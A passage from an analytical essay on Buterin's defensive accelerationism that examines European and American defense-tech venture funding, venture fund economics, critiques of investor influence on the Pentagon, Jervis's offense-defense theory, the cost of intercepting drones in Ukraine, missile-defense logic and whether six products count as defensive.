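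Both years set records, but DSR's share of European venture funding rose partly because funding for other startups fell. Between 2022 and 2024, DSR funding grew by 30 percent while the European venture market as a whole shrank by 45 percent, which multiplied the share by about 2.4 (1.30 ÷ 0.55). If the market had stayed the same size, the share would have risen only from roughly 4 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. In 2025 the market grew by 16 percent and DSR funding still grew much faster, which is better evidence of investors' enthusiasm.

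The 2026 edition says DSR funding grew 55 percent that year, although $8.7 billion is 67 percent more than the first edition's 2024 total of $5.2 billion. Databases often add investments that are reported late, so Dealroom has presumably raised its 2024 total to about $5.6 billion since the first edition. All of the growth came from rounds of $100 million or more. Funding in smaller rounds fell by more than a tenth, so founders looking for a first investment faced a slightly worse market than the year before.

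### The categories and Buterin's domains

The reports divide DSR into six categories but give no total for crisis preparedness. The crisis preparedness figures below are therefore the DSR total minus the other five categories, and rounding could shift them by $100 million or more.

| DSR category | 2024 | 2025 | Main recipients | Closest domain in Buterin's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, understanding and decision-making | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Drones, satellite imaging, military AI | Macro physical defense |
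| Freedom of operations and mobility | Almost $0.5 billion | $0.85 billion | Rockets, missiles, battlefield robots | Macro physical defense |
| Energy security and climate change | Over $0.9 billion | Just under $0.86 billion | Nuclear fission and fusion | Macro physical defense |
| Security of critical technologies | Nearly $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | Quantum computers, AI chips | Cyber defense, loosely |
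| Supply chain resilience | Over $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion | Materials, recycling, manufacturing | Macro physical defense |
| Crisis preparedness | About $1.2 billion | About $1.7 billion | Biotechnology, drug discovery | Biological defense |

The first two categories, which are closest to the battlefield, received about 29 percent of DSR money in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025, so military work's share barely grew. The largest increase was in quantum computers and AI chips. Quantinuum alone raised $800 million, nearly as much as all the European energy startups in the table combined.

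Some of these categories fit Buterin's domains poorly. He wanted energy systems that a village could run itself, but seven of the ten largest energy deals in 2025 were for nuclear power. The critical technologies category includes encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but most of its money goes to hardware, including quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the encryption now in use. No category corresponds to information defense.

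Battlefield awareness and health preparedness received similar amounts of funding, with health slightly ahead in 2024 and slightly behind in 2025. Both totals depend on a few very large investments. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, accounts for $600 million of the 2025 health total, which would otherwise be about $1.1 billion. Helsing and the drone maker Quantum Systems together raised €940 million, more than half of the awareness total.

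The health category also has a broad definition of crisis preparation. The first edition's examples include a graphene brain implant, and the second's include software that simulates clinical trials. These products may be valuable, but they would do little to detect an outbreak or clean the air in a school. The awareness category is broad too, since some of its satellite companies also have commercial customers.

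Awareness funding in 2025 was 7.4 times its 2020 level, which implies a 2020 total of around $240 million. Health funding, by contrast, peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, and had fallen by half by 2024. It recovered somewhat in 2025 but remained far below the peak.

The NATO Innovation Fund has an interest in these figures because it invests in the sector, and it defined the six categories itself. The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced the first report and a new chief adoption officer in the same press release. The officer's job includes helping defense ministries adopt startups' products. In the second edition, one of the fund's partners urges banks and private equity firms to invest. The fund therefore has a reason to prefer a broad definition, though this doesn't make the totals wrong. *2025 Was a Breakout Year for Defense Tech Startups* gives a much smaller figure for European defense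 tech that year, $2.48 billion. That is close to the $2.6 billion in the two battlefield categories, so citing $8.7 billion as money for weapons overstates the amount more than threefold.

### American totals

The American figures vary even more. *2025 Was a Breakout Year for Defense Tech Startups* puts funding for American companies at $14.2 billion in 2025. Most other counts combine American and foreign companies, although American companies raise most of the money. Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) reports $49.1 billion from the data firm PitchBook and $17.9 billion from CB Insights. Struta (2026) gives S&P Global's count as $29 billion, and The Washington Times (2026) cites $9.6 billion from Crunchbase. The highest total is about five times the lowest, mainly because the firms disagree about which dual-use companies to include.

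PitchBook's figures are hard to reconcile. In August 2025, *2025 Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) gave PitchBook's total for 2024 as $37.9 billion, but the firm's more recent figure for that year is about $27 billion. Funding grew by either 30 or 80 percent in 2025, depending on which 2024 total is used. For 2026, *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites a PitchBook figure of $19.8 billion for the first quarter alone, a record. Yet *VCs are pouring billions of dollars into defence tech* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a PitchBook figure of only $12.3 billion for almost the whole first half, which must be based on a narrower definition. Both 2026 figures show growth over the year before, so the counts agree that funding is rising but not on how much.

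Government orders are a better guide to what the startups sell. Each year the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, ranks 100 privately backed American national security companies. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) uses the group's data to report that federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to such companies in fiscal 2025, up 22 percent. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) cites an estimate that the 100 companies received only 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract money.

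Investors are therefore paying mostly for orders they expect later. They value Anduril at $61 billion, about 14 times what the government committed to the whole group in a year. Garfinkle reports that early-stage defense startups are raising money at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue, and that Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, sees "a bit of a bubble."

These databases show that the sector grew, but they can't show that d/acc contributed. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, cites figures showing that American venture investment in defense startups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, the year before Buterin wrote his essay. War and rising military budgets are much more obvious causes. The totals don't show what investors would otherwise have bought, so they can't be used to estimate how much money moved from cryptocurrency to drones. They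 also combine offensive and defensive technology. Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund put strike missiles and anti-drone systems in the same category.

### Protection that few people pay for

Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, which is something people can benefit from without paying and can use without leaving less for others. In his reply to Buterin, Nielsen noted that safety and security are often public goods, and that d/acc left open how to make them more profitable.

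Clean indoor air is a good example. Suppose far-UVC lamps in a railway station cost $50,000 a year, and each of 20,000 commuters would avoid enough illness to value the lamps at $5. The total benefit is $100,000, twice the cost. But no commuter will spend $50,000 for a $5 benefit, and anyone who refuses to contribute still breathes the same air. In general, if the cost is c and person i gains bᵢ, the lamps are worth installing when

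b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≥ c,

but a person acting alone will buy them only if his or her own bᵢ is at least c. The commuters' families and colleagues also benefit from fewer infections, and they may never enter the station.

Clean air isn't a pure public good, because a landlord might recover some of the cost through higher rents, and a hospital might save money by having fewer staff out sick. A company could support itself by selling to such customers, but it would collect only part of the value it created, and a venture investor can earn a return only on that part.

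Vaccine makers had this problem even though governments bought their products. Nielsen wrote that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Selling to a government doesn't guarantee that a company will receive anything close to what its product is worth.

National defense has the same economics as clean air, because an interceptor over a city protects residents whether or not they paid for it. Governments therefore collect taxes and buy the defense themselves. In *What comes after the peace dividend*, the venture investor Nathan Benaich (2025) calls defense a public good and asks policymakers to treat it as one. He is right about the economics, but the same reasoning would also justify public money for air filters in schools.

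Budgets explain the difference. The Pentagon has requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, and defense ministries buy equipment every year, even in peacetime. Health ministries can also place large orders, as Kate Bingham's taskforce did for Covid vaccines, but much of that demand ends with the emergency. A venture fund that plans to hold its shares for ten years therefore has good reason to prefer companies that sell to the military.

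### What a fund needs from a sale

Suppose a $100 million venture fund owns 10 percent of a company when someone buys it. If the company sells for S, the fund receives 0.10 × S, so recovering its capital once requires

S = $100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion.

That only gets the original money back. Schwarz writes that most venture investors aim for three to five times what they put in. If the fund's backers want $300 million after the managers take 20 percent of the profit, the fund must collect a total G such that

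G − 0.20 × (G − $100 million) = $300 million.

The fund must bring in $350 million, so if it owns 10 percent of each company, the companies must sell for a combined $3.5 billion. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of returns. In a fund with 33 companies, about two would therefore have to bring in $210 million between them, and each would have to sell for just over $1 billion. A company that sold for $50 million after years of useful work would make almost no difference to the fund, even if its founders became rich.

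A company valued at five times its yearly revenue needs $200 million in revenue to be worth $1 billion. How many sales that takes depends on its customers. The prices below are invented to show how those customers differ.

| Customer | Price | Sales needed each year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $200 for an air purifier | 1 million purifiers | Persuading each household |
| Schools | $5,000 for clean air | 40,000 schools | Tight budgets, and benefits that go to people outside the school |
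| Banks and hospitals | $100,000 for security software | 2,000 institutions | Strong competitors |
| Defense ministries | $20,000 for an interceptor | 10,000 interceptors, perhaps in one order | Slow purchasing, and a customer that can cancel |
| Users of free open-source tools | Nothing | No number is enough | Anyone can copy the product |

Venture investors favor companies whose customers have large budgets, and states have the largest. Cyber defense companies can realistically sell to banks and hospitals too, which helps explain why they attract venture money without relying on armies.

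Investors in defense companies also have trouble when they need to sell. Schwarz quotes an investor-side estimate that a software company may sell for 10 or 15 times a base figure, apparently annual revenue, while defense companies normally sell for one or two times that figure. At two times revenue, a company needs $500 million in annual revenue to sell for $1 billion. An investor who bought shares at 17 times revenue would then need revenue to grow 8.5-fold to break even, and more if the company issued shares to later investors.

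The European sales listed by Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund give a rough sense of what a venture fund could earn. In 2025, IonQ bought the quantum computing company Oxford Ionics for €1.1 billion, and Destinus, which makes drones and missiles, bought the aviation AI company Daedalean for $225 million. In 2024, Safran bought Preligens, whose software analyzes satellite images for armed forces, for €220 million. Of the three, only Oxford Ionics would have returned a $100 million fund that held a 10 percent stake. The same stake in Preligens would have returned about a quarter of the fund.

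The evidence on sales of American defense-tech companies is mixed. Defense News, using PitchBook data, reports that the value of defense-tech exits (company sales and stock market listings) tripled to $54.4 billion in 2025, but Struta, using S&P data, says that acquisitions stalled. Pickard (2026), in *Where do great defense startups go?*, followed the companies that had dropped off the Silicon Valley Defense Group's list and found that most were still private, so their early investors are still waiting for an exit.

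The government's budget calendar makes the wait harder. In CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), Mela Louise Norman, a partner at the venture firm New Vista Capital, writes that a hardware company may need $100 million or more to build a factory, and that investors won't provide it without firm evidence that the government will buy the product. Congress often misses its budget deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level and delays new programs, while the startup has to keep paying its engineers. Norman wants Congress to pass budgets on time and sign more multiyear contracts. These changes would help both the army and her firm's investments.

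### Schwarz's case against speed and scale

A fund that depends on one slow customer has a strong reason to try to change that customer. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in her 2025 article that investors have tried to change the Pentagon, and that the military is adopting their habits as a result.

She argues that startups can't wait for the Pentagon's contracts. A startup has to raise money every 12 to 18 months and is supposed to be worth more each time, whether or not it makes a profit, while the Pentagon has often taken 18 to 24 months to complete a contract. The startup's backers therefore press the Pentagon to buy faster, in larger quantities and with more tolerance for failure. They also exaggerate what the technology can do, because high expectations raise the company's value. In her account, officials eventually come to regard speed and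 scale as military virtues, even when caution would save lives.

Schwarz provides good evidence of the pressure that venture firms and defense technology companies put on the government. The venture firm a16z spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, and more than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture firms. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 because the rules for an intelligence system contract kept it from competing. It won the case and later the contract, worth $823 million.

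Her evidence that military thinking has changed is more open to dispute. The Pentagon's Replicator program aimed to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, about the time a startup might have between funding rounds. The Army named an experiment "10X Platoon," echoing investors' talk of tenfold returns. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an a16z audience that winning wars required moving fast and breaking things, though not the law or the Constitution. A general who talks like an investor may still test weapons carefully, so this language is weaker evidence than the lawsuits.

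Schwarz fears that flawed AI will reach the battlefield and harm civilians, that promises of perfect information will be used to justify more surveillance, and that an industry built for rapid growth will benefit from the expectation of war. She presents these mostly as likely effects and does not trace a particular civilian death to a venture-backed product. She accepts that armed forces might benefit from more agility and that some autonomy may give them an advantage.

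A later essay, *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026), cites Ukraine, where soldiers earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for equipment. Destroying a tank earns 40 points and killing a Russian soldier earns 12. The scheme is a disturbing example of market thinking in war, but Ukraine is fighting an invasion with limited supplies, and its government had reasons unrelated to venture funds to ration equipment this way.

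*The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon avoid many of its usual contracting rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many it had or which had moved from prototypes to production, and in 2025 congressional auditors found continuing problems with the data. This supports Schwarz's concern about oversight, since officials can't judge whether faster buying works if they don't keep track of what they bought.

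The same article suggests that investors don't deserve all the blame for the change, since many officials already wanted what they were pushing for. NASA used these agreements in the 1950s. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, attacked the Pentagon's bureaucracy in a speech on September 10, 2001, and a later secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford in 2015 to win back technology companies. An Army procurement officer then noticed that a new law allowed successful prototypes to go straight into production under these agreements.

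The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their annual spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The five largest traditional contractors spend far more on lobbying and receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. Even if venture capital now dominates the Pentagon's thinking, venture-backed companies have received little of its budget so far.

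### The investors' reply

Investors answer that slow purchasing is dangerous. Benaich says Dimitrios Kottas, a former Apple engineer who founded the defense company Delian Alliance Industries, told him that hostile countries are already building lethal autonomous weapons in large numbers, so debating whether to put a missile on a drone is pointless. Benaich adds that European defense ministries often require bidders to show three years of previous revenue from the same ministry, which no new company can have. That requirement is hard to defend, even though both men would profit from easier rules.

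People without a fund to promote share some of these complaints. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 NSIB Report Card* (2026) says that poor coordination, funding and procurement are holding back American military technology while China continues to outproduce the United States. The foundation isn't neutral, since it favors a strong military, but its finances don't depend on a startup selling for $1 billion.

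Ukraine provides the best evidence for the value of speed. According to Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund, it produced about 4 million drones in 2025, compared with around 1 million worldwide in 2023. Schwarz herself notes that Ukrainian brigades can buy directly from manufacturers. If they had to wait two years for each contract, Russia would have time to develop defenses against a drone before the first one arrived.

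This shows that an army may need to buy quickly, but not that it should check less. Dropping the three-year revenue rule would remove a barrier without endangering civilians, but skipping tests of whether a weapon can tell a school bus from a tank would put people at risk. Kottas conflates buying faster with checking less because he treats the ethical debate as one more cause of delay.

He cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which new technology devastated conventional forces and Azerbaijan used drones to retake territory from Armenian forces. The war shows the danger of falling behind, but it also supports the other side's argument by showing that cheap, quickly made weapons can help an army advance.

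Schwarz and the investors could agree on more than they seem to. A government can sign a contract in two months and still record its price, its purpose and whether the product worked. The Pentagon's auditors were asking for little more than that, and these records would give both sides better evidence about whether speed had made anyone safer.

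## When a weapon or a surveillance system counts as defensive

Almost any company that sells to an army or a police force can describe its product as defensive. Political scientists have tried to define the word more strictly, mainly to explain why countries that want peace still end up in arms races and wars. Their theory is useful for judging Buterin's condition about defense, but less so for his condition about central power, because it concerns what states do to each other rather than to their own residents.

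### Jervis's four worlds

The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that a country's efforts to make itself safer tend to make other countries less safe. Suppose two neighbors want only to keep what they have, and one buys tanks in case the other attacks. The other can see the tanks but can't be sure of the motive, so it buys tanks too, and both have spent money without becoming any safer.

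Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that the security dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, meaning that territory is easier to hold than to take. It is also milder when people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a country can then protect itself without alarming its neighbors. Each condition can hold or not, which gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
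|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous, because peaceful countries behave like aggressors | Some mutual fear, but everyone can be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is possible, but a buildup gives warning | Safest |

Jervis thought that in most periods defense had the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons looked alike. Europe before 1914 was closer to the most dangerous case, in which the weapons look alike and offense has the advantage, partly because its leaders believed that attacking was easier. Trench warfare soon showed that they were wrong, so a mistaken belief that offense has the advantage can do as much harm as a real advantage.

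In this account, "advantage" can refer to how much a country must spend on defense to offset each dollar an enemy adds for attack. It can also refer to whether striking first is better than waiting, given the weapons both sides already have. A missile shield could be affordable and still make striking first more tempting.

Jervis considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. His examples include forts, warning systems and Russia's nonstandard railway gauge, which keeps foreign trains from running directly into the country. He also considers citizen militias better suited to defense because they may lack the ability or the will to conquer. By that reasoning, Switzerland's part-time army fits both of Buterin's conditions unusually well.

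### Objections to the theory

Between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis gave some hard cases of his own. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Germany built forts on its western border in the 1930s, and its foreign minister expected them to keep the French out and so give Germany more freedom to act in Central Europe. Jervis argued that other cases are still clear, and that it is often possible to say whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defense.

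A country may also need offensive weapons for a defensive purpose, such as retaking occupied land. Russia assembles attack drones at Alabuga, more than 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine, and Ukraine has sent long-range drones to attack the site. Ukraine's drones are offensive by Jervis's definition, but they may protect Kyiv as effectively as an interceptor does.

Some skeptics argue that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much as technology advances. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war varied widely from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. This may be because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the land it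 takes, and a hacker must protect his own computer, so a new tool tends to help both sides.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense because they also depend on how often leaders choose to fight. Cannons did make castle walls less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire helped stop armies in the First World War. Even if the balance between states stayed the same, a single person could become able to kill many more people, which is much of Buterin's worry about engineered pandemics. But if the skeptics are right about states, speeding up military defense will achieve less than its supporters hope.

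*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that easier attack does not always make states worse off. In its mathematical model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few weapons. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. If the real world works this way, improving defenses where attack is very easy could make states worse off before it makes them better off. That would complicate the case for d/acc, although a model of two states leaves out terrorists and viruses.

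Scholars also disagree about whether drones favor attackers or defenders. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) summarizes both sides. Some researchers emphasize that cheap drones can get through expensive air defenses. Others think the defender benefits more, partly because an offensive needs infantry to concentrate and drones force them to scatter.

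### The price of stopping a drone

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, drones of Iranian design that explode on impact, provide enough figures to apply Jervis's measure of price. Suppose an interceptor costs c and hits with probability p, and the defender can see each result before firing again. The defender needs one shot with probability p, two with probability (1 − p)p, three with probability (1 − p)²p, and so on. This averages 1/p shots, so the average cost of stopping a drone is

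c × (1/p) = c/p.

Defense is cheaper if c/p is less than the attacker's price per drone.

Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that an interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and cites President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that the drones succeed more than 60 percent of the time. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, and a missile for NASAMS, another air defense system, costs slightly over $1 million. The calculations below use $4,000 per drone and assume, in the missiles' favor, that the missiles never miss.

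| Weapon | Price (c) | Chance of a hit (p) | Average cost per drone stopped | Multiple of a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, reported success rate | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | 0.2 |
| Interceptor drone, kills per flight in February 2026 | $4,000 | 24% | $16,800 | 0.5 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 100% | $1 million | 29 |
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 100% | $3 million | 86 |

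The 24 percent comes from Ukraine's report of about 6,300 interceptor flights and more than 1,500 kills that month. That rate is probably too low for this purpose, since some interceptors may have returned and flown again. Zelenskyy's estimate, in razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*, is about $10,000 per Shahed, which falls between the two results.

The price of a Shahed is uncertain too. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000, the midpoint between the lowest estimate, $20,000, and a commonly cited $50,000. One analyst put the price closer to $80,000. The interceptor drone is cheaper than a Shahed at any of these prices. If a Shahed costs $35,000, a $4,000 interceptor only has to hit more than about 11 percent of the time (4,000 ÷ 35,000) to cost less per kill than the Shahed it destroys. A Patriot costs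 more than a Shahed even if it never misses.

The formula leaves out the cost of radar and crews, and it applies only if there is time for another shot. If the defender has to launch three interceptors at once, each with a 60 percent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is 94 percent (1 − 0.4³), at a cost of $12,000. Russia also sends foam-and-plywood decoys to use up interceptors, which lowers the average price it pays per target. A Patriot may still be worth firing at a Shahed that is about to hit a power station, because the station is worth far more than the drone.

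Supply matters as well as price. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Ukraine's security council says the country made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

By spring 2026 the cheap interceptors seemed to be working. The share of incoming targets that Ukraine stopped rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia then increasingly switched to jet-powered drones, with about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). The first jet model flew about twice as fast as the propeller-driven Shahed, and the new models cost several times as much to build (Meduza, 2026, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote'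 to Russia's new jet-powered drones*).

Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's jet drones in late September. Two months later, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that the rate had risen to 77 percent. That week, 255 jet drones still got through, compared with about 70 drones of all other types. In October, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* that stopping a jet drone cost between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon.

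A defender can spend less than the attacker and still fail to stop the attack. Suppose a jet drone costs $140,000, and a faster interceptor costs $10,000 but hits only one time in five. Each kill costs $50,000 on average, far less than the drone, but the defender may not have time for five attempts before the drone reaches an apartment block.

The advantage therefore changed sides at least twice within a year, which is evidence against treating "defensive" as a permanent property of a product. Analysts made a similar mistake after the 1973 war in the Middle East. According to Jervis, they first concluded that $20,000 missiles had restored the defender's advantage over half-million-dollar tanks, but further study left this in doubt. The recent shifts don't refute the skeptics, though, since shooting down drones is only one part of the war and is weak evidence of how easily either army can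 take a town.

### How a shield can help an attacker

Missile defense against nuclear weapons can be dangerous even if it works. Suppose a country has 100 warheads that it would fire only in retaliation, and its rival builds a shield that stops 90 percent of any warheads fired. If the country fired all 100, 10 would get through. If the rival struck first and destroyed 80 on the ground, only 2 of the remaining 20 would get through.

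| | Warheads that land if the rival doesn't strike first | Warheads that land after a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 20 |
| Shield that stops 90% | 10 | 2 |

Without the shield, a first strike would be suicidal, because the 20 surviving warheads would destroy the attacker's largest cities. With the shield, only two would get through, and a reckless leader might decide that was survivable. The other country knows this, so in a crisis it might fire early to avoid losing its weapons. It could also build more of them. To land ten after a first strike, it would need 500 warheads, since a fifth would survive the strike and a tenth of those would get past the shield (500 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10).

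A real shield might favor the attacker even more, because it has a limited number of interceptors. 100 warheads might overwhelm it, but 20 would not. The shield therefore works best after its owner has attacked first and destroyed most of the enemy's warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union acted on similar reasoning in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. Its preamble says that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each country could protect only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty left most people in both countries undefended, but letting each side protect some of its missiles made a first strike less useful to the other.

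A serious drawback of the treaty was that it left most people in both countries undefended against an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller nuclear power. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted protection from countries such as North Korea. Clifford's remark about the book in which a North Korean missile starts a nuclear war fits this argument. A shield that can stop one missile does little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russia has to trust that the shield will stay small. This is why the treaty also banned building a base that a country might later expand quickly into a nationwide defense.

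President Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviets. In the example, sharing wouldn't remove the danger, because whichever country struck first could still reduce the other's retaliation to two warheads. A missile shield does badly on Buterin's test of whether one would mind an enemy having it, even though it destroys only incoming weapons.

Defenses can be dangerous when each side's safety depends on its ability to hurt the other. This concern has little bearing on interceptor drones over Kharkiv, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and shooting down a Shahed doesn't prevent Russia from retaliating. A weaker version of the danger can arise in conventional war, as it did in 1973, when Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered its troops.

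### Why components are harder to classify

Observers can often tell what a complete weapon is for from its range, warhead and location. The ABM Treaty relied on clues like these. It restricted new early-warning radars to the edges of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country might guide interceptors. It also counted any missile tested against strategic missiles as an interceptor, whatever its owner called it.

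A component may offer no such clues. A camera-based navigation module, such as Zero Industries', works the same way in an interceptor as in a drone carrying explosives to a refinery. The module has no range or warhead of its own, and its maker may never see the finished aircraft.

An autonomous navigation module probably helps attackers more than defenders. An interceptor usually flies near its own side's radar, which can direct it toward the target. A drone hundreds of kilometers inside enemy territory has no friendly radar to guide it and has to navigate on its own. A company that advertises its module with pictures of interceptors may be accurately showing how its current customers use it, but that is little evidence of what the module does best.

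Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian entrepreneur who used to make pet cameras, says in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones* that his companies now sell cameras and guidance modules to more than 200 Ukrainian drone manufacturers. One early product steers a drone over roughly the last 500 meters after its operator has picked a target. His companies make such systems for interceptors, for attack drones at the front and, in some cases, for long-range strikes. To supply only defensive weapons, he would have to monitor what all these manufacturers build.

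Investors who back several companies face much the same difficulty. Defense Builder, an accelerator for the Ukrainian war effort, gives startups about $10,000 and four months of help. To Vima's *Startups Power Ukraine's Defense With Drone Swarms* (2026) describes two of them. BlueShadow wants to station 48 autonomous boats 10 to 12 kilometers off Ukraine's coast as a barrier, while Wingtech makes drones that resist jamming and fly up to 300 kilometers to attack. The barrier is more defensive because of where it would operate. But BlueShadow's navigation software could presumably guide a boat much farther, and Ukraine has already used explosive boats to damage Russian warships.

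### Six products

Buterin's two conditions and his concern for privacy lead us to ask whether a product favors defense, avoids concentrating power and protects privacy. The answers below are for each product's typical use, and several could change with a different owner or design.

| Product | Favors defense? | Avoids concentrating power? | Protects privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air filter | Yes | Yes, because any household can run one | Yes, because it needs no personal data |
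| Interceptor drone | Mostly, though it can cover advancing troops | Depends on who may own it | Mostly, though some detectors locate drone pilots |
| Navigation module | No, it probably helps attackers more | Depends on the buyer | Mostly, if it doesn't keep its pictures |
| Zero-knowledge proof for a drone | Neither, because it serves whatever the drone does | No, unless the law gives an independent official a say | Protects the army's secrets more than residents' |
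| Border tower | Yes against an army, but it mostly watches civilians | No | No |
| License plate network | Partly, by helping police find criminals | No | No |

An air filter easily counts as defensive, but it could also support an attack. A government planning to release a virus would want to protect its own people first, much as a country planning a nuclear strike would want a missile shield. Making filters available to everyone would remove the attacker's advantage, so Buterin's preference for open designs has a strategic benefit as well as a political one.

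Jervis's theory is about relations between states, so it doesn't address objections from the people a system watches. The border tower is the clearest example. It can't move, carries no weapon and gives warning of an approach, so it is close to his ideal of a defensive system. Mexico has no reason to fear that American towers will be used to invade it. But someone who lives beside one may reasonably object to the camera. A company's product can therefore be defensive in the strategic sense and still completely fail Buterin's condition about central power.

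License plate readers can't be used to invade anyone either, but they favor defense only if the police are the defenders and the people they search for are the attackers. That fits a search for a kidnapper, but not an investigation of a woman for having an abortion. Designing the readers to keep less data could help. New Hampshire makes police delete most plate records within three minutes unless there is a match with a wanted vehicle. Police can still find a stolen car with a reader that works this way, but they can't reconstruct where everyone drove last month.

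Of the military systems on the list, the interceptor has the strongest case for counting as defensive. It poses little threat to an enemy that stays within its own borders, and it would be poorly suited to controlling a population, though police could use it to bring down a journalist's drone. Whether it concentrates power depends on who owns it. Ukraine lets units buy directly from manufacturers, which leaves some decisions to people near the front. If hospitals and power companies could also own interceptors, the technology would come closer to Buterin's idea of protection that doesn't depend on a central authority, but a hospital might shoot down the wrong aircraft.

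### Does national defense protect a decentralized society?

The best argument for including national defense in d/acc is that a conquered society loses both its privacy and its decentralization. An occupier can read people's messages, dissolve their town councils and arrest anyone who objects. In the Latent Space interview, Azhnyuk mentions the Ukrainians killed in Bucha and the children taken from occupied areas. Encrypted messaging offers limited protection when soldiers can search people's phones at checkpoints, so people who care about privacy have a strong interest in preventing occupation.

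Ukraine also offers some evidence that decentralization can help a country defend itself. Matlack and colleagues interviewed 12 soldiers, officials, volunteers and businesspeople in Kyiv in 2024. One drone instructor claimed to know grandmothers who had built hundreds of drones, and said small workshops could be safer than large factories because Russia targets the factories. Soldiers and builders shared complaints and solutions in group chats, and often fixed problems within weeks. Most interviewees worked with drones, so they had reason to speak well of this arrangement, and the workshops were slower because volunteers did so much by hand. But Russia's missiles gave Ukraine a practical reason to spread production out.

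A host of the Latent Space podcast raised the main difficulty with Azhnyuk, that his technology would spread to other people. Azhnyuk accepted some responsibility for later uses but said that Ukraine was like a person facing a wolf in a forest, who should deal with the wolf before consulting Greenpeace. This is a good answer from a Ukrainian engineer in 2023, but it is less convincing from a company in a country that nobody is invading. It also doesn't explain what happens to the weapon after the threat has passed.

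The best reply to the case for national defense is that governments can turn the same tools inward, and that the tools can change hands. An army that learns to find soldiers hiding in a forest can also find protesters or refugees there. Elections and coups change who gives the orders, and companies look for new customers when a war ends. Knowledge is also much harder to take back than a missile. Matlack and colleagues, who strongly support Ukraine, warn that the spread of whole networks of drone builders, pilots and instructors would be a security problem for NATO countries.

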